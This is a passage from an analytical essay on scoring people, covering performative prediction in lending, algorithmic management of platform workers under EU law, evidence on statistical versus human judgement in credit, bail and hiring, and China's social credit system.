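A score of 4 percent would be too low, because the interest rate that goes with it raises the actual risk to 6 percent. A score is correct only if it equals the risk that results from using it. That requires s = 0.04 + 0.5s, so the only correct score is 8 percent.

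| Score | Default risk that results |
|---|---|
| 4% | 6% |
| 6% | 7% |
| 7% | 7.5% |
| 8% | 8% |
| 12% | 10% |

A lender can arrive at 8 percent without knowing any of this. If it starts at 4 percent and sees 6 percent of such borrowers default, it will probably conclude that its score was too low and raise it. Each update halves the remaining distance to 8 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that results from its use, so that retraining on that data gives the same model back. They proved that retraining leads to a stable model if people's outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the example, if each point of score added a full point of risk, the score would keep rising until default was certain.

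Stability reassures the lender but not the borrower. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the lender predicts 80 defaults and gets 80, so an accuracy check finds nothing wrong. Yet only 40 would have defaulted at the lowest interest rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradicts them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that when predictions are self-fulfilling, stability may guarantee nothing about performance.

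A stable score need not even be the most accurate one. A common measure of error squares the gap between the score and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. The average error is about 0.074 if the lender gives everyone in the example a score of 8 percent, and only 0.040 if it gives everyone zero. The score of zero is wrong about the level of risk, but it leads to fewer defaults, and rare events are easier to predict than common ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish two ways to predict well. A company can learn what people are going to do, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. (Using someone's profile to choose a persuasive message is another kind of steering.)

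This weakens the defence that a perfect credit score prejudges nobody. If the score is accurate partly because of the terms the lender attached to it, some people it correctly labels as bad risks would have been good risks on better terms.

The 0.5 in the example is invented, and the real figure is hard to measure. A lender that uses a smooth formula to set each borrower's rate from their record cannot easily separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the record. Randomly varying the rates would help, and comparing borrowers just above and just below the boundary of a rate band might too. Without such a measurement, the theory shows only that accurate scores can conceal harm, not how often they do.

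### How platforms score their workers

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), an article by two staff members of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire people, offer them jobs, set their pay and dismiss them. Part of a worker's score comes from customers, who rate each trip or delivery, and the rest comes from the app's records of things such as refused jobs and missed shifts. A platform can adjust a worker's income every day, whereas a bank's refusal of a loan is a single decision.

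Deliveroo's old booking system in Italy, for example, scored riders on how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at peak times, and let those with higher scores choose their shifts first. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The formula ignored the reason for an absence, so it penalized strikers whether or not anyone at Deliveroo meant it to. This is close to what the census judges feared, since using a basic right lowered a person's score.

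The largest case so far concerns deactivation, or blocking a worker's account. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. The authority ruled that this broke the general ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects in the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, and that Uber had told drivers too little about it. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint.

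Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021.

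If the figure is right, it counts against the idea that platforms dismiss people by algorithm on a large scale. It is weaker evidence against domination, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. A low number of dismissals could mean that drivers were in little danger of being dismissed or that they were careful to avoid it.

A Human Rights Watch survey suggests a larger problem in Texas. Nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. That would mean platforms cut off roughly one worker in seven without good reason. However, the survey relied on workers' own accounts, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

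### What the Platform Work Directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is the EU's most detailed attempt to limit this power. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can have rights such as a minimum wage and sick pay, so a low score threatens less of their livelihood.

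Most of the rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about them while they are not working or offering to work. They also may not use personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as the right to join a union. This last ban almost directly addresses the fear expressed in the census judgment.

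Platforms must also tell workers the main factors their automated decision systems use, how much each one counts and what can lead to deactivation. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account. The worker must receive written reasons by the time the decision takes effect, and a reply within two weeks if they ask for a review. These two rights do not cover people whom a 2019 EU regulation treats as business users. Platforms must consult workers' representatives about major changes to their systems and provide a private channel where workers can talk to each other. Regulators can impose fines up to the GDPR's highest limit for breaches of the rules on algorithms.

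The directive limits how companies may use their power over workers but leaves much of that power in place. It does not ban ratings, set a minimum score for deactivation, or stop a platform from giving the best jobs to the highest-scoring workers.

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most EU countries are late in passing them. Only four met the deadline of 2 December 2026, as Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic met some of the requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli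 counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft by the day before the deadline.

*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) noted in November that the chamber representing Germany's states had asked the government for a bill, and had suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly instead of using subcontractors. Workers in the countries that have yet to act depend mainly on the GDPR and existing labour law. These were enough for the rulings against Uber and Deliveroo, but only after years of work by drivers, unions and campaigners.

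### Whether people conform when someone is watching

The best-known evidence comes from studies of how people's online behavior changed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* compared Google searches before and after the revelations in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that people had rated as likely to cause trouble both with the government and in their private lives. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects also fell.

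Both studies measured what people did instead of asking how they felt, which is their main strength. But everyone heard the news at about the same time, so neither could compare people who knew about the monitoring with similar people who did not. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with events, and the bombing of the Boston Marathon had raised it only two months earlier. Avoiding a web page is a much smaller sacrifice than staying away from a demonstration. Both studies also concern secret government surveillance rather than scoring.

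The St. Gallen experiments are better evidence on scoring because the experimenters controlled who expected an AI to assess them. But people who try to seem more analytical for an interview are not giving up a right by doing so.

Platform workers have more at stake. In research by Human Rights Watch across a dozen countries, drivers said that they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. These are the drivers' own explanations, collected by an organisation that campaigns for them, and they do not reveal how common the behaviour is. A stronger test would change how much refusals count for some drivers and not for others, and then compare what they accept. Platforms could run it easily, but they have little reason to publish the results. (Chinese local point schemes, which reward and penalise specific conduct, offer another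 possible test.)

The evidence makes it likely that people adapt to a score when their income depends on it and they know or can guess what it rewards. It gives much weaker support to the wider claim that scoring makes citizens give up political freedoms.

### Whether transparency and competition would be enough

Many people would accept that hidden scores give companies too much power but think this could easily be fixed by making companies reveal how their scores work and letting people choose between scorers, so that nobody has to depend on one formula.

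Transparency deals well with the uncertainty that troubled the census judges, and it helps people challenge a score. The Dutch case against Uber grew partly out of French drivers' efforts to obtain data about the decisions that affected them. But a driver who learns how much each refusal counts against them has more reason to accept a dangerous ride. The borrower in the example also gains little from seeing the formula, because the interest rate still doubles the risk of default. Disclosure reduces domination only if someone outside the company, such as a court, a regulator or a union, can use the information to make the company change its decision.

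The theoretical case for competition is stronger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a company's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data. A traffic app that everyone uses can reroute traffic across a whole city, while one of five rival apps can reroute only its own users. In the lending example, suppose borrowers could easily find other offers, so that each point of one lender's score added only 0.1 points of risk instead of 0.5. The stable score would then fall from 8 percent to about 4.4 percent.

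This works only if the rivals judge people differently. Lenders that all buy the same credit score may compete on price and service, but they will all see the same low score for an applicant. And the companies that sell scores compete for lenders, not for the people they score, so they have more reason to offer accuracy than leniency.

Platform workers face another obstacle, because a driver who leaves an app usually leaves years of good ratings behind. The directive tries to make leaving easier by letting workers take their ratings to another company. The transfer is voluntary, but drivers with excellent ratings will be the most eager to use it. A new platform might then assume that anyone who arrives without ratings is hiding bad ones, and a driver with a poor record would lose the chance of a fresh start.

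## The view that scores are fairer than human discretion

If a bank gave up credit scores, someone would still have to choose between applicants, probably after a short conversation and under time pressure. Defenders of scoring therefore compare scores with real loan officers, recruiters and magistrates, not with an ideal judge. They argue that a score usually predicts better than these people. Using a score can also let in people whom human judges wrongly turned away, and it leaves a record that an outsider can check.

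### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for the accuracy of scoring in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared the clinical method, in which an expert weighs the facts about a person and reaches a conclusion, with the mechanical method, in which a fixed rule or equation produces the answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In one study, counsellors predicted the grades of new university students they had interviewed. A formula that used only school rank and an aptitude test did at least as well.

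Later reviews found much the same pattern. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* covered 136 studies and found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior to expert judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of the mechanical method at about 10 percent. The formula was clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were clearly better in only a few. In many studies the two performed about equally well, which still supports the defenders' case because a formula costs less than an expert.

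Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema every week, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick to the formula. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often, and they override the formula in cases where it would have been right.

People are also inconsistent. Mullainathan, an economist, points to studies in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews for American technology jobs. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of the first answer affected their view of the rest. The AI tool's scores did not vary with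 the time of day, and the share of women on shortlists based on them was over 10 percentage points higher.

The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have found work a year later and how senior the job would be. This result is impressive, but the outcome depended on other employers' choices, so a tool that had learned what employers like would do well even if they like the wrong things.

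### What replaced the loan officer

Lenders once gave great weight to an applicant's character, which a loan officer judged from reputation, references and an interview. American credit bureaus collected reports on people's drinking and marriages. Until a 1974 law banned discrimination by sex and marital status, lenders often ignored part of a wife's income. A newcomer with a perfect payment record could do worse than someone with a bad one whom the loan officer knew from church. A scorecard removes most of these advantages because it doesn't include the loan officer's impression of the applicant.

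Some of the clearest figures on access to credit come from Gates, Perry and Zorn's *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), a study from the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac. It compared how human underwriters and the company's software rated loans that Freddie Mac had bought through a programme for lower-income borrowers. The underwriters would have accepted about half of the loans, while the software would have accepted nearly nine in ten and was also better at identifying those that went bad. Freddie Mac was promoting the software, so it had an interest in this result. The sample also contained only loans that some lender had already made, so it cannot show how many refused applicants the software would have accepted.

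Einav, Jenkins and Levin's *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (2013) studied an American car finance company whose profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan after it adopted automated scoring. The company demanded larger down payments from risky buyers and offered larger loans to safe ones, so some people gained access to credit while others lost it. Differences in profit between its dealerships also shrank, which suggests that the score made up for poor local judgement in some places.

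### Finding discrimination

A rejected applicant who suspects a loan officer of prejudice will find it hard to prove. The officer may lie about the reason for the refusal or may not know it. Comparing the applicant with others seldom settles the matter, because some other difference could nearly always explain the decision.

Defenders of scoring answer that software can be easier to examine than a person. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, argue that an algorithm requires its builders to be far more specific than human decision-makers usually are. They have to choose the outcome it predicts, the information it uses and the records it learns from, and an investigator can examine each choice. If an employer trained its software to predict whom past managers promoted, the data may well reflect those managers' prejudices. The investigator can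 also change one fact about an applicant and run the program again to see whether the score changes, a test that can't be repeated on a loan officer's past decision.

This defence works only if the company keeps its data and old versions of the model, and someone outside it can examine them. Defenders of scoring must therefore also answer Citron and Pasquale's complaint about secret scores. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors themselves accept that algorithms, as organisations now use them, can increase the risk of discrimination. An investigator also needs a definition of discrimination, and different measures of fairness can conflict.

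### The New York bail study

After an arrest, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, which makes it a good test of prediction. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied more than 750,000 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74 percent of defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. State law told judges to consider only this risk, so the main algorithm predicted it too. (The study uses "crime" as shorthand for this outcome.)

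The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees on some of the cases and tested it on others. The model used each defendant's current charge, past record and age, but not race or sex. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court.

This does not prove that using the model would have led to better decisions. The records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. A judge may have jailed someone because of a threat or a sign of drug use that nobody recorded. Reject inference in credit scoring faces the same problem. Researchers could partly get around it in the court data because cases were assigned to judges more or less by chance, and some judges were much more lenient than others.

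Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and stricter judges release 80 of 100 similar ones. The researchers start with the 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, so they don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. They have the model pick the ten riskiest and count those as jailed. Then they compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judges released. In the real data, the model did better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional defendants to jail.

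To simulate a policy for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. They then checked how far the results changed if the jailed had been more dangerous than they looked. In the main simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. The second option would mean jailing roughly 150 of every 1,000 defendants instead of 260.

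Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while racial disparities shrank. The model could therefore improve on judges' decisions even if the judges were also trying to prevent violence or avoid racial inequality, aims that the model ignored.

The researchers also built a model to predict whom the judges would release, and it did better than the judges. The model keeps a judge's general policy but drops whatever varies unpredictably from case to case, including the impression a defendant makes in the courtroom. Those impressions seem to have made the decisions worse on average. This is evidence against the view that meeting people face to face makes a judge more accurate, though it doesn't settle whether defendants are owed a hearing for other reasons.

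### When real judges received scores

The simulations assume that courts would follow the model. Virginia courts began using risk scores for some sentences in the early 2000s, but judges were free to ignore them. The scores were meant to keep many low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for a lighter alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above the threshold, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

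Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, but total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age was part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so they received higher scores, but judges were reluctant to lock them up. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

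Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame for what they do. Many of the judges' apparent errors may therefore have been decisions to put leniency ahead of risk, though a defender of scoring could conclude instead that the judges wasted a useful tool. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that studies like the one in New York overestimate how badly judges predict, since a reluctance to jail teenagers probably affects bail decisions too. If they are right, courts could achieve some of the simulated gains only by giving up a moral view that many people share.

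Discretion also affected how judges treated defendants with the same score. Racial disparities grew in the Virginia courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence, although there was no evidence that they grew across the state as a whole. Judges in those courts were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, and some also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. Adding a consistent score does not necessarily make an inconsistent process fairer. As Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote of earlier results from Kentucky and Virginia, the effects depend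 crucially on how judges use the tools.

### Whether everyone generalises

One complaint about scoring, which applies even to accurate scores, is that it judges people by what others like them did. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer replied that people who claim to judge each case individually are generalising too. A recruiter who trusts an applicant because of a steady work history relies on a belief about people with such histories. Even eyewitness testimony counts as good evidence only because people who see something clearly usually report it correctly.

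One of Schauer's examples was a rule that made American airline pilots retire at 60. Many pilots over 60 fly perfectly well, so the rule seems unfair to them. Replacing it with individual medical tests would still involve generalising, because a test looks for signs that usually go with poor flying and will be wrong about some pilots. On this view, the choice is between generalisations that have good evidence behind them and generalisations that do not. Schauer still thought that society has good reasons to forbid some accurate generalisations, including many based on race, because people overuse them and they deepen existing exclusion.

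Critics reply that evidence about a person's own conduct differs in kind from statistics about a group. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one spectator probably got in without paying, yet it would be outrageous for a court to make him pay on that basis alone. The court could fairly rely on a witness who saw him climb the fence, even though witnesses are sometimes wrong. Unlike the number of unpaid seats, the witness's report is about him in particular, and it depends on what he did, because if he had bought a ticket there would probably have been nothing to report.

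This is persuasive about the past, but a lender wants to know whether an applicant will default next year. Her missed payments last year don't settle that. They count against her because other people who missed payments often went on to default. Her own record, like her postal code, is therefore useful to the lender only through a generalisation about others. Schauer is right about this much, and critics should drop the complaint that scores generalise while people do not.

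The reply can be rebuilt on different ground. A borrower has some control over her payment record and can improve it, but she cannot become older at will, and moving to a better postal code costs money. A score based mainly on conduct gives people a fair chance to earn a better one. This reason has nothing to do with accuracy, so it can justify leaving out information that would improve the forecast. Somebody then bears the cost, perhaps a good payer whom the less accurate score turns away. (Eidelson also gives people's own choices special weight, but as a matter of respect.)

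It also helps to explain the Virginia judges' decisions. A sentence is meant both to punish a past act and to guard against future ones, and a defendant's youth raises the predicted risk but lowers the blame. No improvement in the forecast could settle how a judge should weigh one against the other.

### Applicants who chose a machine

People who find machine judgement degrading would presumably avoid it when they can. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment with real applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Of the applicants who chose, 78 percent picked the AI.

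The firm made job offers to 9.73 percent of applicants in the AI-interview group and 8.70 percent in the human-interview group, a relative increase of 12 percent. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 percent more likely to be in the job a month after starting. The recruiters had mostly expected the AI interviews to produce equal or worse results. The later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

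In a survey, applicants rated AI and human interviews as about equally fair, though they found the AI less natural. About 3.3 percent of those interviewed by AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0 percent of those interviewed by people. This difference is suggestive at best, because only 14 percent of invited applicants completed the survey and few of them reported discrimination.

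The 78 percent figure is weaker evidence about dignity than it looks. Applicants could talk to the AI whenever it suited them, including straight away. Even among those who had come to a recruitment centre in person, 69 percent chose it, so the convenience of interviewing from home cannot be the whole explanation. But applicants who were slow to choose received a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. When the firm assigned applicants to the AI, about 5 percent of interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also points out that the experiment covered only one recruitment provider, one labour market and one kind of job.

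More importantly, a human recruiter reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the AI agent told applicants this at the start of the call. The AI interviews also covered more topics, so applicants may have had more opportunity to speak for themselves. The results are good evidence that many people do not mind explaining themselves to a machine, but they are hardly evidence that people accept being judged by one.

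Applicants are more likely to drop out when an interview has no interviewer. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, requiring applicants to record answers on a platform without an interviewer cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points compared with requiring no interview. A live online interview cut it by 17 points. People in a separate experiment thought the recorded format was less fair and expected more competition. Effort also matters. The AI interviews in *Better Together* (2025) took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of the applicants invited to them completed them.

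Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested how much applicants care who decides. They showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features and asked which they would rather face. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Increase in percentage points |
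|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision with AI help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The audit is central to the defenders' case, but it mattered least to the job seekers it is supposed to protect. They valued human review of rejections about equally whether the system made few mistakes or many. That fits the idea that people want a chance to reply for its own sake, although they may have doubted that a review in a bad system would help. The job seekers were choosing between descriptions, with nothing at stake, but they still gave accuracy and human judgement almost equal weight. They would have found a system that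 decided alone and wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified people about as attractive as one with a human in charge that wrongly rejected 30 percent.

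## China's social credit system and the case for scoring trustworthiness

China's social credit system is a collection of records, blacklists, rewards and local point schemes. The government hopes that people, companies and officials will behave more honestly if a record of their conduct follows them. Lenders and courts use scores to make decisions that somebody has to make anyway, but the social credit system is also meant to change behavior, so better predictions alone would not make it a success.

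### The government's argument

China's cabinet, the State Council, made the case for the system in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). It complained that commercial fraud, fake goods, tax evasion and academic cheating continued despite repeated bans, and thought that people lost too little by breaking trust and gained too little by keeping it. It also wanted courts to enforce more of their rulings. *Credit Will Speak* (Yin, 2014), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, presented the system as the authorities' answer to fake products, unsafe food and corrupt deals.

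Part of the problem was that serious offenders could move elsewhere and repeat their misdeeds without much consequence, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Suppose a trader can make 100,000 yuan by selling fake cooking oil, with a one in five chance of getting caught and a fine of 200,000 yuan. The fine costs him 40,000 yuan on average, so cheating pays. If getting caught also loses him 400,000 yuan of future business, because banks and buyers in every city can see his record, the average cost rises to 120,000 yuan. Cheating then no longer pays, even if the government hires no more inspectors.

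The State Council therefore wanted departments and regions to share their records and act on them together, so that people who break trust "meet with difficulty at every step". Its plan extended beyond traders to include credit records on every citizen, honesty files on civil servants and blacklists for people who spread rumours online. The aim was to raise "the honest mentality and credit levels of the entire society".

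Credit bureaus elsewhere grew up mostly as private businesses. In *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*, a report for the magazine *Foreign Policy* (Mistreanu, 2018), Zhang Lili, a Peking University researcher who helped design China's system, explained why the state should take on this role. She argued that Western market economies had centuries to develop, while China's grew so fast that people need the government to keep businesses in check. The sociologist Zhang Lifan told Mistreanu that the ruling party had itself created the distrust in Chinese society during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when political campaigns turned friends and relatives against each other. Both could be right, but if the party did create the distrust, people may have reason to distrust it when it offers to certify who is trustworthy.

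The government's more recent statements are mostly about business. In March 2025, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, which call social credit a basic system of the market economy. The guidelines also apply to officials. A local government that breaks its promises to investors is supposed to get a bad record and lose access to some public money.

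### Blacklists and company files

The best-known part of the system is the Supreme People's Court's list of judgment defaulters, people who could pay a debt or fine that a court has ordered but refuse to. The court launched it in 2013 and publishes names and partly hidden identity card numbers to shame people into complying, according to Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*. Defaulters cannot buy tickets for planes or high-speed trains, or stay in luxury hotels. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2023 that the list contained 8.54 million people, roughly 1 percent of working-age adults. (Mistreanu gave a figure of 170,000 in 2018, which must be far too low or cover only part of the list. MERICS found just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies in 28 cities alone, and between 70 and 90 percent of the entries were for judgment defaulters.)

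Many countries let courts seize wages or property from people who won't pay their debts. Chinese courts find this harder because they have a fairly low status in the political system, so there is a reasonable case for making refusal unpleasant in other ways. The case is strongest for a rich debtor who hides his money and flies around the country, and much weaker for small debts. One company that failed to pay a fine of about 600 yuan ended up on the same list as firms that had defaulted on billions. Some schools have turned away children because their parents were on the list. A travel ban may also make it harder for a salesman to earn what he owes.

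The journalist Liu Hu learned he was on the list when a travel app refused to sell him a plane ticket. He had lost a defamation case over an article that accused a man of extortion, and had sent the money to the wrong account. He paid again and sent the judge proof, but heard nothing. He later met the judge through connections and asked him in person, but was still on the list when Mistreanu wrote about him. He could still fly if he booked with his passport instead of his identity card. His complaint is that he had no voice, and it arose without any algorithm judging him.

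Other agencies keep lists for their own fields, such as tax, food safety and the environment. Under a policy of joint punishment, an offender on one agency's list can face penalties from many others. Those on the most serious lists may lose access to public contracts, tax breaks and civil service jobs. Agencies also publish redlists of people and companies whose good conduct earns them privileges such as faster paperwork. Some of these lists have been rather arbitrary. During the pandemic the city of Zhengzhou redlisted every hospital assigned to treat Covid patients, while Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance.

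Companies are the system's main target. A company's file combines basic registration data with its permits, penalties, irregularities and any listings. If an agency blacklists the company for severe untrustworthiness, it can also punish the legal representative and the people directly responsible, so that they can't close the business and open another. Companies have no single national score, although some agencies and cities rate them in their own ways. *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a government plan to make these ratings more consistent through unified rules, partly to help small businesses get loans.

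Most of the social credit system is less algorithmic than an ordinary credit score. MERICS found officials working with Excel sheets and the chat app WeChat, and for various sector blacklists only 10 to 25 percent of the records reached the central databases. A person is either on a blacklist or not, depending on what a court or agency has decided about their own past conduct, and the list doesn't predict what they will do. The objection that scoring judges people by what others did therefore hardly applies. A different objection is that a penalty for conduct in one area spreads to many others, which is also a central concern in the EU's definition of social scoring.

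### A thousand points in Rongcheng

Some local governments do score residents. In Rongcheng, a city on the coast of Shandong province, each of the 740,000 adults starts with 1,000 points. Residents lose five points for a traffic ticket. They gain five for an award from a department and 30 for an award from the city, such as one for an act of heroism. They can also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity.

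The points determine a grade, from A+++ down to D, though some offences lower the grade directly. A drunk driver, for example, drops straight to a C. Residents with a triple A get about $50 off their heating bill each winter, can rent public bicycles without a deposit and may get better terms on bank loans. When Mistreanu visited, about 90 percent of residents had an A. The city wants most people to have something to lose, so it does not need the score to rank them, as a bank would.

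The villages around Rongcheng run their own points systems. In one, according to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, a man earned two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, another villager earned 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan, and two women earned ten each for having a son in the army in Tibet. High scorers get more rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee. The television earned 15 times as many points as a day's work, which favours people with money over people with time, and the two mothers earned points for their sons' service rather than for anything they did themselves.

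Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas conducted the most detailed study of such a scheme, analysing the rules of a city they call Meritown and interviewing over 100 residents and officials. According to SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, 124 of the 389 rules reward people and 265 punish them. The table shows some of the rules.

| Conduct in Meritown | Points |
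|---|---|
| Helping with disease control in the pandemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteer work | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask in the pandemic | −10 |
| Private tutoring by a public school teacher | −20 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |

Someone who abuses a relative can cancel the penalty with 300 hours of volunteering. A court would look at intent and circumstances, but adding up points lets different kinds of acts offset each other. A failed business also counts as much against a person as abuse does, although an honest person can go bankrupt.

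Zhang Lili says people in Rongcheng accepted their scheme because it basically deducts points only for breaking the law. In Meritown, the law already penalised 66 percent of the offences that led to deductions, and local officials had created their own penalties for the remaining third or so. A further 71 severe offences lower a person's grade at once. Political conduct makes up a quarter of these, the largest share of any type, and two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is a legal way for Chinese citizens to complain about officials. Penalising petitions lets officials discourage complaints about themselves and makes the score partly a measure of obedience.

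Officials do not escape, since the scheme marks down public servants for playing cards at work or treating people rudely. But they also have more ways to earn points. Rural residents do worst, with 28 percent of the penalties and 6 percent of the opportunities for reward, compared with 12 and 48 percent for urban residents. (These shares presumably leave out the many rules that apply to everyone.)

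Only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities run schemes like Meritown's, and some of the others are much milder. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes scores from 0 to 1,000 in Xiamen and Fuzhou, which the cities calculate with models similar to those used for credit scores. People look them up on a phone app. MERICS compares such municipal scores to airline loyalty programmes, because people join voluntarily and can lose only minor rewards. Few people had joined, with accounts activated by about 5 percent of the population in Xiamen, 15 percent in Hangzhou and 1.5 percent in Wuhu. The comparison does not fit Meritown, where every adult has a score and the police monitor people with a D.

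### Where the single score came from

The Chinese government does not give every citizen a single score that decides how they live, though many people outside China believe it does. MERICS found that an all-encompassing score was not part of the original plan. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese law at Leiden University, told Mistreanu that a single score for 1.4 billion people could not work technically or politically.

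The belief comes largely from Sesame Credit, or Zhima Credit, a commercial product from the company behind the payment app Alipay. It scores users who opt in from 350 to 950, based on factors such as their spending and their contacts on the app. In 2015 its technology director told the magazine *Caixin* that buying nappies would count as responsible, while playing video games for hours could count against a user. Foreign readers could easily mistake this for government policy. The company's general manager later denied that the product was meant to measure character, honesty or moral value, and said it did not share data with the government without users' consent.

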